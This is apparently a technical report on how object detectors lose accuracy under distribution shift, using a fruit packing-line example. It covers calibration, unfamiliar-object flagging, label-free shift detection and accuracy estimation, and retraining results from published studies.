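A model that is well calibrated on one dataset can be poorly calibrated on another. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) describes an image classifier trained and calibrated on two collections of digit images, then tested on a third. Its expected calibration error was 1.54% on the first two collections and 16.2% on the third.

Detectors aren't necessarily as badly calibrated. *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) reports calibration errors of 8.5% on one set of street scenes, 8.7% on another and 5.5% on clip art, lower than those of a Faster R-CNN baseline. The metric is a version of expected calibration error (ECE) for detectors, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for digits.

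Scores can also be too low. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (Soon and Hsieh, 2026) tested three open-vocabulary detectors on everyday objects from COCO. With the same form of prompt, GroundingDINO's average score was 0.18 for small objects (under 32 by 32 pixels) and 0.52 for large ones. To find half the objects, it needed a threshold of 0.129 for small objects and 0.476 for large ones. A bruise 8 pixels across is well within the small group, so a threshold that works for whole apples could easily remove it.

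The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. For the same large objects, the average score fell from 0.40 with a specific name such as "a dog" to 0.19 with "an object". If the manager changes the prompt from "bruised apple" to "damaged fruit", the old threshold may no longer be suitable, even with the same apples and lamps.

In the COCO tests, boxes of all sizes were correct more often than their scores implied, and the average gap was larger for small objects. But the expected calibration error (ECE) was about the same for small and large objects (0.102 and 0.110), presumably because ECE gives more weight to the many boxes with low scores.

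These results don't contradict the giraffe's score of 0.96, because the COCO tests used objects that the prompt described, while the giraffe belonged to no class on the detector's list. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* says that a shift can make a detector overconfident or underconfident, and that the error can vary by class and size. So the company can't assume that subtracting a fixed amount from every score would correct the error.

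The common remedy, temperature scaling, divides each raw value z by a constant before converting it to a score. With a constant of 2, an apple with a z of 3 scores 0.82 instead of 0.95. Engineers choose the constant that best matches the scores to the results on labelled images. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) cites evidence that well-designed corrections of this general kind, made after training, can beat methods that build calibration into the training. But the labelled images have to resemble those the detector will process, because a constant chosen using warehouse images could make the scores on the packing line worse.

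### What a new threshold can and cannot do

Suppose the company tests a bruise detector on 1,000 apples, 50 of them defective, and tries two thresholds.

| Threshold | Defects found | False alarms | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 40% | 67% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 40 | 190 | 80% | 17% | 20% |

With a lower threshold, the detector flags 200 more apples, of which 20 are defective and 180 are sound. Its scores barely separate the two groups, and changing the threshold doesn't change the scores.

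Recalibration wouldn't help with this. It could usefully correct the scores of those 200 boxes to about 0.1, but temperature scaling keeps the boxes in the same order, so the company would have the same choices between missed defects and false alarms. Ten defective apples also have only boxes scoring below 0.2 or no box at all. A still lower threshold might recover some of the apples that have boxes, but not those without one.

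The lower threshold may still be worthwhile. If people check every flagged apple, they inspect 230 instead of 1,000 and catch 80% of the defects. If a machine sends flagged apples straight to the juice plant, the company loses 190 good ones. The right threshold depends on the cost of missing a defect and the cost of flagging a good apple.

Soon and Hsieh chose the best possible confidence threshold for each object size group. This raised F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, by 0.102 for large objects but only 0.001 for small ones. They also tried raising the confidence scores of small objects to make up for their size. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) for small objects from 0.102 to 0.047, but average precision over small and large objects together fell from 0.500 to 0.476 because more false alarms moved up the ranking.

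### Flagging unfamiliar objects

Some methods check whether an object resembles the training data without relying on the confidence score. Lee and colleagues take the features inside each box and measure how far they are from the average features of each known class. They then compare the distance to the nearest class with the distances for known objects of similar size, treating objects cut off by the image border separately. On this test, the giraffe ranked in the bottom 0.2% for familiarity. With a threshold that accepted 95% of known objects, between 14% and 44% of the boxed unknown objects were also accepted, depending on the datasets. The method also failed on a zebra that looked like a horse.

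When Lee and colleagues used the last layer of the backbone in the tests with everyday classes, a known object looked more familiar than an unknown one 93% of the time. With a layer near the output, the figure was 65%. They argue that later layers need not keep information that doesn't help separate the known classes.

*SAM3-O2D2*, a method from Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt (2026), uses SAM 3 as a second opinion and needs no additional training. It works as follows:

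1. The ordinary detector draws its boxes. Suppose it puts a box labelled "cow" on an elephant.
2. SAM 3 searches the same picture for each class name that the detector used, in this case "cow".
3. If SAM 3 finds a cow in roughly the same place, with an IoU of at least 0.2 and a high enough score, the method accepts the detector's box. Otherwise it flags the box as unfamiliar.

In the main test on COCO images, a cut-off that kept 95% of known objects let through 6.6% of unknown ones. The best earlier method that needed no examples let through 25.4%. On another collection, Open Images, the rates were closer, at 16.5% and 18.9%. Görnhardt and colleagues suspect that some of those errors came from the labels, because a few objects labelled as unknown, such as a bottle, belonged to a known class. On more realistic pictures that mixed known and unknown objects, 16.2% of the unknown ones passed,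 compared with 51.2% for the earlier method.

SAM3-O2D2 did worse on small objects: 21.7% of unknown small objects passed, compared with 3.7% of unknown large ones. It also did somewhat worse in poor light. It took about 0.1 seconds per picture on a powerful graphics processor, which might be fast enough for the packing line.

The method also catches ordinary mistakes. At the same cut-off, it flagged 5% of the boxes in pictures of known objects, and nearly all of those had the wrong class or contained no object. Only 0.27% of the boxes were on real, correctly named objects that SAM 3 failed to find.

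SAM3-O2D2 can only check boxes that the detector has drawn, so it never examines a stone that gets no box. In the tests on unknown objects, the detector drew no boxes in 37% to 76% of the pictures, depending on the dataset.

A bruised apple causes a different problem. The warehouse detector labels it "fruit", SAM 3 searches for "fruit" and finds the apple, and the method accepts the box. The label is correct, but the company needs to know the apple's condition, and the method only checks whether the class name fits. Even that check isn't always strict enough. In one of the published failures, SAM 3 accepted a pineapple as a "potted plant".

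The company could instead have SAM 3 search for "bruised apple", but that would be zero-shot defect detection rather than a test of familiarity. SAM 3 does poorly on many specialised classes without examples. SAM3-O2D2 would be more useful for catching a stone that the detector has labelled "fruit".

A distance test might catch a badly rotten apple if the apple's features were far enough from those of the training apples. But it could also flag an undamaged apple of an unusual variety, and it would probably miss a faint bruise.

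### Agreement between frames

An operator might trust a label more if it stays the same while the apple moves past the camera. Park and colleagues treat this stability as a measure of quality in their unlabelled conveyor videos. They write in their abstract that results demonstrate improved stability, but they report no measurements. They also expect their orchard-trained YOLOv8 to have high precision on the conveyor, with perhaps a minor loss from the domain shift.

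The stability score goes down each time the label changes. Suppose an apple rolls past the camera for 30 frames, and its bruise is visible in 8 consecutive frames in the middle. A classifier that correctly labels what is visible in each frame changes from "fresh" to "bruised" and back, so it scores 1 − 2/30, or 0.93. A classifier that misses the bruise and labels every frame "fresh" gets the maximum score of 1.

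The majority vote that Park and colleagues use for the final label also fails here. The correct classifier labels 22 frames "fresh" and 8 "bruised", so the final label is "fresh" even though the apple is bruised. Voting can remove occasional errors caused by motion blur, but it can't correct an error that the new lamps or background cause in most frames. A rule that rejects an apple after several consecutive "bruised" frames would catch this one, though it might also reject more sound apples.

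Their other measure for the videos is the share of apples with a defect label. It can also be correct when the individual labels are wrong. If 50 of 1,000 apples are defective and the system flags 50 sound ones instead, the measured share is still 5%, the same as the true share.

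## Testing for a shift before labels are available

Nobody has labelled any pictures from the packing line yet, but the company can take thousands of them in a morning. Unlabelled pictures can show that the images have changed, and sometimes roughly how much accuracy a detector has lost as a result.

### Comparing simple measurements

The easiest test is to measure the average brightness and hue of each picture and use the detector's boxes to estimate the number of apples and how large they appear. The company then compares these measurements for two sets of pictures, such as today's and those from the week it last checked the detector.

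The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves. If 80% of apples had an average hue below 33 degrees last week and 35% do today, the gap at 33 degrees is 45 percentage points. The test converts the largest gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. Testing four measurements gives four chances of a false alarm, so a common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by four.

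New lamps and greener apples can both shift the hue of the images. A grey card fixed at the edge of the picture helps tell them apart, because a new variety of apple doesn't change the card's colour. Counts of bounding boxes can also mislead, since a detector that misses apples in dim light will make the conveyor look emptier than it is.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Averages of brightness and hue can miss a change in texture or background. A more thorough test compares the features that a neural network computes for each picture. One such test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), starts by scoring how similar two pictures' features, x and y, are:

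similarity = e^(−(distance between x and y)² ÷ σ)

The score is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for very different ones. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, set σ to the median distance between pictures in the two sets combined. The test then averages the similarities:

MMD² = average within the old set + average within the new set − 2 × average between the sets

If the averages are 0.60 within the old set, 0.56 within the new set and 0.50 between them, MMD² is 0.16. It would be close to zero if both sets came from the same distribution.

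To test whether an MMD² of 0.16 could be due to chance, software repeatedly shuffles all the pictures into two random groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD² each time. If 7 of 999 shuffles give 0.16 or more, the p-value is (7 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1), or 0.8%.

A p-value depends on the number of pictures as well as the size of the shift, so it can't measure the shift by itself. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, used MMD to compare training pictures with night-time street scenes. The average p-value was 0.03 for the original training set and 0.15 after Xu added computer-generated night scenes, which Xu took as proof of a smaller shift. With more pictures, the second comparison might well have been significant too. Xu's detection scores are better evidence that the shift mattered. A detector trained only on daytime pictures scored 31.8 mAP at night, compared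 with 45.5 for one trained on equal numbers of day and night pictures.

### The domain classifier

Another way to compare two sets is to train a classifier to tell them apart:

1. Mark every picture "old" or "new" according to where it came from, which requires no inspector.
2. Split each set in half, keeping all the pictures of any one apple in the same half so that the classifier can't succeed by memorising apples.
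3. Train the classifier on the first halves.
4. Measure its error rate, e, on equal numbers of old and new pictures from the second halves.

The error gives a distance between the sets:

distance = 2(1 − 2e)

A classifier that can only guess has an error of 50%, which gives a distance of 0. A perfect classifier gives a distance of 2, and one with an error of 2% gives 1.92. This distance roughly estimates the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

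A distance of 1.92 between the warehouse and the packing line is expected, because the classifier can distinguish black rollers from a concrete floor. The manager already knew that the two places look different. The distance is also a poor guide to the detector's accuracy, because the features that the classifier uses may not affect the detector.

In published results, the measured size of a shift is only loosely related to the loss in accuracy. Mao and colleagues measured the distance from ordinary COCO pictures to two harder test sets, using another feature-based measure on which larger numbers mean a bigger difference. The distance was 132 for their own COCO-O and 41 for COCO-C, a set of COCO pictures with added noise, blur and other damage. Faster R-CNN lost 55.7% of its score on COCO-O and 49.8% on COCO-C, so a distance about three times as large went with only a slightly larger loss.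 In one of Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, the old and new sets showed the same objects from different angles. Their tests detected the shift, but it did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

The distance is more useful for comparing different days on the same packing line. The company could use a day when sorting went well as the reference, then calculate the distance to each of the next 30 days, with their usual mix of growers, varieties and dirt on the lens. If those distances all fall below 0.5, a later day with a distance of 1.0 is worth investigating. Even with no real difference between the days, chance would give the distance a standard deviation of about 0.14 with 200 test pictures.

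The classifier can also help explain an unusual day. Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking at the pictures it most confidently assigns to the new set, which on the packing line might show wet fruit or a failing lamp. If an inspector labels those pictures and the detector does badly on them, the shift is probably harmful.

### How many pictures a test needs

Rabanser and colleagues tried many combinations of features and tests on small pictures of digits and everyday objects. They simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating the pictures or removing part of a class, among other changes. The table shows how often three of the methods detected a shift.

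| Method | 100 pictures | 1,000 pictures | 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the model's class scores | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 43% | 61% | not tested |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method used class scores that the model already produces, so trying it would cost the company almost nothing. But Rabanser and colleagues tested image classifiers, and a detector's scores also depend on which objects it boxes. Shifts that affected only some of the pictures were harder to detect. When a shift affected one picture in ten, the class-score method detected it 54% of the time with 1,000 pictures. A fault in one lane of a ten-lane packing line could therefore go unnoticed unless the company tested each lane separately.

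Newer methods try to work with less data. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) favours one called Detectron when there are fewer than 100 samples. It trains extra classifiers to agree with the original on familiar data and disagree with it on the new data. If they disagree much more easily on the new data, the original classifier's training gives little support for its answers there.

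Other methods check one picture at a time. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes monitors that compare each new picture with the training pictures, using features from large general-purpose networks such as CLIP.

Testing pictures in batches is usually more reliable but slower. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that larger batches generally improved detection, but that the delay could be a problem for drones. The delay matters less on a packing line, where a camera photographing ten apples a second would get through 1,000 apples in under two minutes.

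### Changing the pictures in controlled steps

To estimate how much a shift reduces the detector's accuracy, the company can alter labelled pictures it already has so that they resemble pictures from the new line. The labels stay valid because a bruised apple is still bruised in a darker picture.

Software should change one property of the images at a time, in small steps. For lamp colour, it can multiply the three channels by factors that start at 1 and move towards those in the earlier example (0.85, 1.0 and 1.2), then beyond them. It can also halve the exposure repeatedly, widen a blur pixel by pixel, increase the JPEG compression, or shrink the apples. The company then plots recall and false-alarm rate against the size of each change. The simple measurements from the new line show where its images fall on the plot. A sharp drop in performance just beyond that range is a warning, even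 if the detector works well today.

The confidence threshold should stay fixed throughout, as it would on the line. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) kept it fixed while testing three detectors that look for missing people in drone pictures. On one of the two datasets, simulated rain reduced recall by at most 11%. Simulating a loss of about 4.5 stops, which leaves less than a twentieth of the light, reduced recall to zero for every detector on both datasets. Real darkness was nearly as bad, and only two of the 759 people in 300 night-time drone pictures were found.

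How different an image looks is a poor guide to how much a detector's performance will suffer. Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated smoke and dust that reduced contrast to almost the same level, but one detector's recall was 39% in the smoke and 6% in the dust.

### What COCO-C can and cannot predict

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) introduced COCO-C, the best-known test of this kind for detectors. The test applies 15 types of corruption to COCO pictures, including noise, blur, artificial weather and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. A detector's corrupted score is its average over all 75 combinations. Dividing this by its score on clean pictures gives the share of its performance that it keeps. The table shows the paper's results for Faster R-CNN, including tests on real driving scenes.

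| Change | Score before | Score after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 15 artificial corruptions | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| City streets, 15 artificial corruptions | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |
| City streets, dense simulated fog | 36.4 | 18.7 | 51% |
| Real driving scenes, clear to rainy | 27.8 | 27.6 | 99% |
| Real driving scenes, clear to snowy | 27.8 | 23.6 | 85% |
| Real driving scenes, day to night | 30.0 | 21.5 | 72% |

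The real changes hurt performance much less than the artificial ones, partly because many of the "rainy" pictures showed little more than a wet road. A company that used the 50% figure as a forecast for its own site could easily be far too pessimistic.

Newer detectors also lose accuracy as image corruption gets worse. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found a steady decline for three recent YOLO models. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which covers 61 detectors, reports that robustness has improved more slowly than accuracy on clean images. In *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026), models trained on COCO coped well with brightness changes and mild blur, but less well with noise and strong blur, which remove detail. Bruises are much smaller than cartons, so a blur test on warehouse images would underestimate the loss of accuracy on the packing line.

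Severity levels are hard to compare between tools. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) shows that two programs can apply "Gaussian blur" of different strengths at the same level. A supplier's claim that its detector tolerates "level 3 blur" therefore means little without the width of the blur in pixels.

Researchers disagree about how well artificial corruption predicts natural shifts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers and found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, are more optimistic. They tested networks that classify every pixel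 of a street scene and found that, across networks, the average score under artificial corruption correlated at 0.76 with the score in real bad conditions.

The two results conflict less than they seem to because the studies compared scores differently. Taori and colleagues first removed the part of each score that ordinary accuracy could explain, as Mao and colleagues did with effective robustness. Agnihotri and colleagues compared the scores directly, so some of their correlation may only reflect that better networks score higher on every test.

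The match also depends on the type of corruption. In Agnihotri and colleagues' tests, the correlation was 0.87 between artificial and real snow, 0.35 between artificial and real fog, and 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) likewise found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others. Even a high correlation mainly helps a buyer choose between detectors, because the buyer can't tell from it how many points a given detector will lose.

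The company can avoid part of this problem by dimming the real lamps. It can photograph the same 200 apples under normal and dimmed light, then count how many of the detector's answers change. This still requires no labels.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) is a method for estimating accuracy directly. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 labelled apples from the old site. Engineers find the confidence score that exactly 900 of those apples exceed. If 820 of 1,000 unlabelled apples at the new site exceed the same score, the estimated accuracy there is 82%. This assumes that scores relate to accuracy in the same way at both sites, but calibration often changes after a shift.

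Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to detectors in *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*. They took ten collections of vehicle images, made many altered copies of nine, and fitted a straight line relating the confidence measure to the true mAP. They used the line to predict the detector's mAP on the tenth collection, then repeated the process with each collection held out in turn.

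The predictions from ATC were off by an average of 4.46 points, which is barely better than a simple guess. The true scores only ranged from 25.2 to 41.2, so guessing the average of the other nine collections each time would have given an error of about 5.0 points.

### Estimating accuracy from stable boxes

Yang and colleagues did better with a measure of how much the boxes move when they disturb the network:

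1. Run the detector normally.
2. Run it again with some of the backbone's features randomly set to zero.
3. Pair up the boxes from the two runs so that they match as closely as possible.
4. Average the IoU of the pairs over all the pictures.
5. Convert this average into an estimated mAP with a fitted line, as before.

The average error was 2.25 points for vehicles and 3.29 for pedestrians. The method assumes that the relation between stability and accuracy is the same in the new place, and that people drew the boxes to the same standard in every collection. It also doesn't account for objects missed in both runs, because an apple that never gets a box has no effect on the average.

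*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) compares the detector's final boxes with the overlapping boxes that non-maximum suppression removes. If a confident final box has many confident neighbours, the detector has probably found a real object. If a low-scoring box has neighbours in nearly the same place, the detector has probably placed several boxes on a spot with no object. The method, PCR, combines the two signals in a fitted line. YOLO26 skips suppression by default, so the company would have to switch to the model's dense head to use PCR.

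The table shows the average error, in mAP points, over four detectors. Yoo and colleagues fitted the line for vehicles twice, first to pictures with changes such as recolouring and rotation, and then to pictures with damage such as noise, blur and fog. Both times, the final test used unaltered pictures.

| Method | Vehicles, recoloured or rotated | Vehicles, noisy or blurred | Pedestrians, both combined |
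|---|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | 7.1 | 11.2 | 6.6 |
| Box stability | 4.9 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| PCR | 3.5 | 5.7 | 3.6 |

PCR had the lowest average error in every column, but every method did worse on vehicles when the line came from noisy or blurred pictures. Yoo and colleagues chose that damage because they considered it more realistic. The size of the error therefore depends heavily on which artificial changes the engineers pick, and they can't know which are right for a new site without labels from it. With an error of 5.7 points in mAP, the company would also have little idea how many bruised apples get through.

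### Agreement between models

The company could also train two models on the same labelled pictures from different random starting points, then count how often they disagree on pictures from the new line. Yoo and colleagues note that in earlier work on classifiers, more disagreement often went with worse performance.

Disagreement between two models sets a lower limit on their average error, because at least one must be wrong whenever they give different answers for an apple. If they disagree on 10% of apples, their error rates must add up to at least 10%, and so average at least 5%. Disagreement doesn't set an upper limit, because two models that make the same mistake agree. Models trained on the same pictures are likely to share many mistakes, such as taking every stem for rot. Yoo and colleagues didn't include agreement between separately trained models in their comparison, so this method's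 error for detectors can't be compared with that of the others.

### Estimates from late 2026

In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) ran a small YOLO detector on artificially damaged pictures of people, covering 17 kinds of damage, and recorded its recall, precision and false alarms at every threshold. They then trained a second network to predict these results from the detector's internal features for one unlabelled picture.

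Using the predictions to choose a threshold for each picture raised the average F1 score from 0.641 with one fixed threshold to 0.660, close to the 0.662 from the best threshold for each kind of damage. The ideal threshold varied from about 0.27 for clean pictures to 0.05 for heavily pixelated ones, so a fixed threshold can be far from ideal. These results cover only the kinds of damage that the researchers simulated, and a film of apple wax on the lens might resemble none of them.

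Changes in how common each class is can also make the estimates less accurate. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that estimates based on average confidence got worse as the mix of predicted labels shifted. A method that used the mix of labels in the training data as its reference was less sensitive to this shift, with most errors below 0.1. But on a packing line, the share of damaged apples changes from lot to lot, so the training mix may be a misleading reference.

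### When the correct label changes

These methods use the new pictures, the detector's outputs or labels from the old job, but not the rule that decides which apples are acceptable in the new job. Under concept shift, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) defines it, the distribution of inputs stays the same, so comparing inputs cannot detect the shift.

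The company's new buyer rejects apples with small scab spots. If 3% of the apples have such spots and the detector accepts them all, its accuracy falls by three percentage points on the day the contract starts. The apples, lamps and camera haven't changed, so the domain classifier does no better than chance at telling new pictures from old ones. The detector's scores and boxes don't change either, so the estimated accuracy stays the same. Perturbed pictures don't help, because they are still labelled by the old buyer's standard.

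These methods could give misleading results in the same way under the manager's original plan. If the warehouse detector puts steady, confident "fruit" boxes on bruised apples, its confidence and box stability will both suggest that it is working very well.

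## Retraining for the new site: measured losses and recoveries

Once inspectors have labelled some pictures from the packing line, the company can measure how much accuracy its detector has lost there and try to restore it. In studies of leaves, weeds and fruit, detectors lost anywhere from almost none to nearly all of their accuracy. Retraining on a few dozen labelled pictures sometimes restored what was lost and sometimes barely helped.

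The usual remedy is fine-tuning. Software starts from the detector's existing weights (the numbers inside the network), runs a labelled picture from the new site through it, and calculates a loss, which is a measure of how wrong the output is. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

The software repeats this many times over the new pictures. Engineers can also freeze some layers, which keeps their weights fixed.

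### Peach leaves in a commercial orchard

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification* (2026), Cánovas-Rodríguez, González-Illán and colleagues trained 14 image classifiers on leaves cut out of public photographs, then tested them on leaves from an orchard in Murcia, Spain. The six classes were healthy leaves, bacterial spot, mites, chewing insects, torn leaves, and stress from causes such as drought. The task is fairly close to apple grading because the classes are kinds of damage and some look alike.

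The study scores the classifiers by macro F1. The F1 score for one class combines its precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Suppose a grader checks 1,000 apples, finds 8 of the 20 bruised ones and wrongly flags 12 sound ones. It classifies 97.6% of the apples correctly, but its F1 is 0.99 for sound apples and 0.40 for bruised ones, so its macro F1 is 0.69.

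In the orchard, 12 of the 14 classifiers did worse than on the public pictures, and the average macro F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.58. The best classifier on the public pictures fell from 0.85 to 0.55 in the orchard and came eighth, while EfficientNetB3 stayed at 0.81.

The figure of 0.21 is rough. It compares a score over six classes with a score over four, because the orchard had no leaves with mites or bacterial spot. The orchard test set was also tiny. The published accuracies match whole numbers of leaves out of 37, and only 7 of the 180 orchard leaves had insect damage, so the test set probably contained one or two of those. EfficientNetB3 and a modified version of it each classified 30 of the 37 leaves correctly, yet their macro F1 scores were 0.81 and 0.56. A single insect-damaged leaf could explain most of that gap, because macro F1 over four classes falls by 0.25 when the F1 of one class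 drops from 1 to 0.

Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues then fine-tuned every classifier on the other 143 orchard leaves. The modified EfficientNetB3 with all its layers retrained did best, with an accuracy of 94.6% and a macro F1 of 0.93. It classified 35 of 37 leaves correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 99% for accuracy. Even this range is probably too optimistic. The researchers tried three depths of fine-tuning on each of 14 classifiers and compared all 42 results on the same 37 leaves, so the best score is likely to be partly due to chance. Some leaves in the training and test sets may also have come from the same photograph, since 73 of the healthy leaves came from 26 pictures.

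The average is a better guide to what a company should expect. Across all 14 classifiers, retraining every layer raised the average macro F1 from 0.58 to 0.72, recovering about two-thirds of the loss.

### The same crop on a later date

A detector can also lose accuracy over time at the same site. Gholizadeh, Rezapour and colleagues (2022) trained Faster R-CNN to find rice seedlings in drone images from one day and tested it on images from three later flights (*Reliable Detection of Minute Targets in High-Resolution Aerial Imagery Across Temporal Shifts*).

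| Flight | Average precision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2018, the training date | 88.8 | 85.5% | 78.0% |
| 14 August 2018, cloudy | 98.1 | 94.8% | 74.7% |
| 12 August 2019, cloud and rain | 98.6 | 97.2% | 61.5% |
| 20 August 2019, algae and standing water | 73.9 | 58.3% | 34.5% |

The detector's average precision was higher a year after training than on the training date, but it fell sharply eight days later because algae had spread across the water. A detector's age is therefore a poor guide to when it needs retraining. On a packing line, dusty fruit from a new grower could be a stronger reason to retrain than the passing of a whole season.

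Recall had already dropped by 12 August 2019, when average precision was at its highest. The detector still ranked its boxes well, but fewer of them seem to have passed the threshold. These figures may be unreliable, because the F1 scores printed beside them don't match the precision and recall.

*From vineyard to vision*, by Rana, Hensel and Nasirahmadi, compares six YOLO detectors on grapes from Italy, Brazil and China, which would make a good test of how detectors handle a new site. The paper describes several as generalising well. However, at least one of its cross-domain scores, for YOLOv10 on red grapes, is the same as the ordinary test score for those grapes, so it is hard to calculate a loss from that result.

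### Does finding fruit transfer better than grading it?

The best evidence that models can handle new produce comes from those that only have to find fruit. In *SegAnyFruit*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a family of small models to outline whole fruit in a picture without a prompt. They used about 733,000 images covering 165 fruit types and kept another 38 types out of training. Their best model scored 68.4 mAP on the 38 unseen types and 64.0 on new pictures of familiar types.

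SAM 3 also scored higher on unseen types of fruit than on familiar ones, at 64.3 against 59.5. An unfamiliar fruit is unlikely to be easier to find, so the pictures of unseen types were probably simpler. Still, there is no sign of a large drop in score for a new kind of fruit.

Lighting caused more trouble. On apples, the best model's score fell from 60.1 in daylight to 48.4 under artificial light at night, and SAM 3's fell from 60.1 to 35.4. The two sets of images came from different orchards, so lighting may not explain the whole drop. A smaller model from the best model's family, built on YOLO26, scored about 49 on both sets.

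These models have a single class, "fruit". The best model scored 94.2 on a test set of healthy and diseased mangoes by outlining both kinds. That is an excellent score for finding fruit, but a packing line also needs to remove diseased mangoes, and the model doesn't distinguish them from healthy ones.

The *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (Qiu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave teams one, five or ten labelled objects per class from image collections that their detectors had not been built for. One collection contained fruit and another contained damaged cars, which allows a rough comparison between finding objects and finding damage. With ten examples per class, all 13 finalists scored higher on the fruit, averaging 52.6 mAP compared with 36.5 on the damaged cars.

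The teams had the same number of labels per class for both tasks, so this comparison is fairer than one between two separate studies. But car-door scratches differ from bruises, and their edges are harder to box than an orange's, which lowers mAP even when a detector finds the scratch. The result is consistent with the peach study, where damage classifiers lost about a quarter of their score. The company's apple finder will probably lose much less accuracy at the new site than any bruise grader it buys.

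Progress on damage also looks slow. The organisers reused the car-damage collection the next year, and *The Second Challenge on Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection at NTIRE 2026* (Qiu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score with ten examples rose only from 48.0 to 50.5. The winning team found that its detector located most objects but often misclassified them, so it had a general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL, check the classes against example pictures.

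### Adapting without labels

Unsupervised domain adaptation retrains a detector with labelled pictures from the old site and unlabelled pictures from the new one. *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift* (Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues, 2026) tested two common versions on weeds in four collections of field pictures.

Adversarial alignment adds small classifiers that predict whether the detector's features came from a picture of the old site or the new one. These classifiers train normally, but the software reverses the sign of their training signal where it passes back into the backbone, so the backbone learns features that make the two sites harder to tell apart. This is a way to reduce the divergence term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

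Making the features match can do harm if the sites differ. Suppose 10% of the apples in the old lots were bruised, but only 1% of those in the new lot are. If the two sets of features become indistinguishable, about 10% of the new apples must have bruise-like features, and at least nine in ten of those are sound.

Self-distillation uses two copies of the detector, called the teacher and the student:

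1. The teacher predicts boxes on an unlabelled picture from the new site.
2. The student receives a version of the same picture with parts hidden, and trains to reproduce the teacher's predictions.
3. The student also keeps training on labelled pictures from the old site.
4. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, for example to 0.999 × teacher + 0.001 × student.

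The student learns to recognise objects from partial evidence, and the slow averaging keeps the teacher stable. But nothing in the process corrects the teacher's consistent errors. If the teacher mistakes every bruise at the new site for a shadow, the student learns to do the same.

Prabhakar and colleagues tried self-distillation on nine moves between collections. It raised the score in seven, sometimes by a lot. For a detector trained on drone pictures of soybean fields, mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 rose from 18.8 to 36.9 on ground-level photographs. But on the move from cotton to soybean, where the original detector already scored 57.8, self-distillation lowered the score to 50.3 and alignment to 42.8. Alignment produced a score on five moves, never gaining more than a point, and its training broke down on another.

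For both methods, the researchers also used labelled pictures from the new field to choose the best of several versions of each detector saved during training. A company with no labels couldn't do that, and it wouldn't know whether adaptation had doubled its detector's score or lowered it. Prabhakar and colleagues used the default settings of one software package, so careful tuning might improve the results, but that also needs labels.

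### Computer-generated pictures

Another way to avoid labelling is to render images in a simulator, which already stores the position of every object. *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data* (Hutter-Mironovova, 2026) trained a small YOLOv8 detector on rendered fruit, photographs of plastic fruit, or both. The table shows mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for six of the eight combinations.

| Training pictures | Plastic fruit, same background | Real fruit, new background |
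|---|---|---|
| 50 photographs | 97.8 | 74.8 |
| 100 photographs | 98.3 | 70.3 |
| 1,000 rendered | 62.6 | 56.5 |
| 5,000 rendered | 65.6 | 51.0 |
| 1,000 rendered and 50 photographs | 97.4 | 74.7 |
| 5,000 rendered and 100 photographs | 98.4 | 68.0 |

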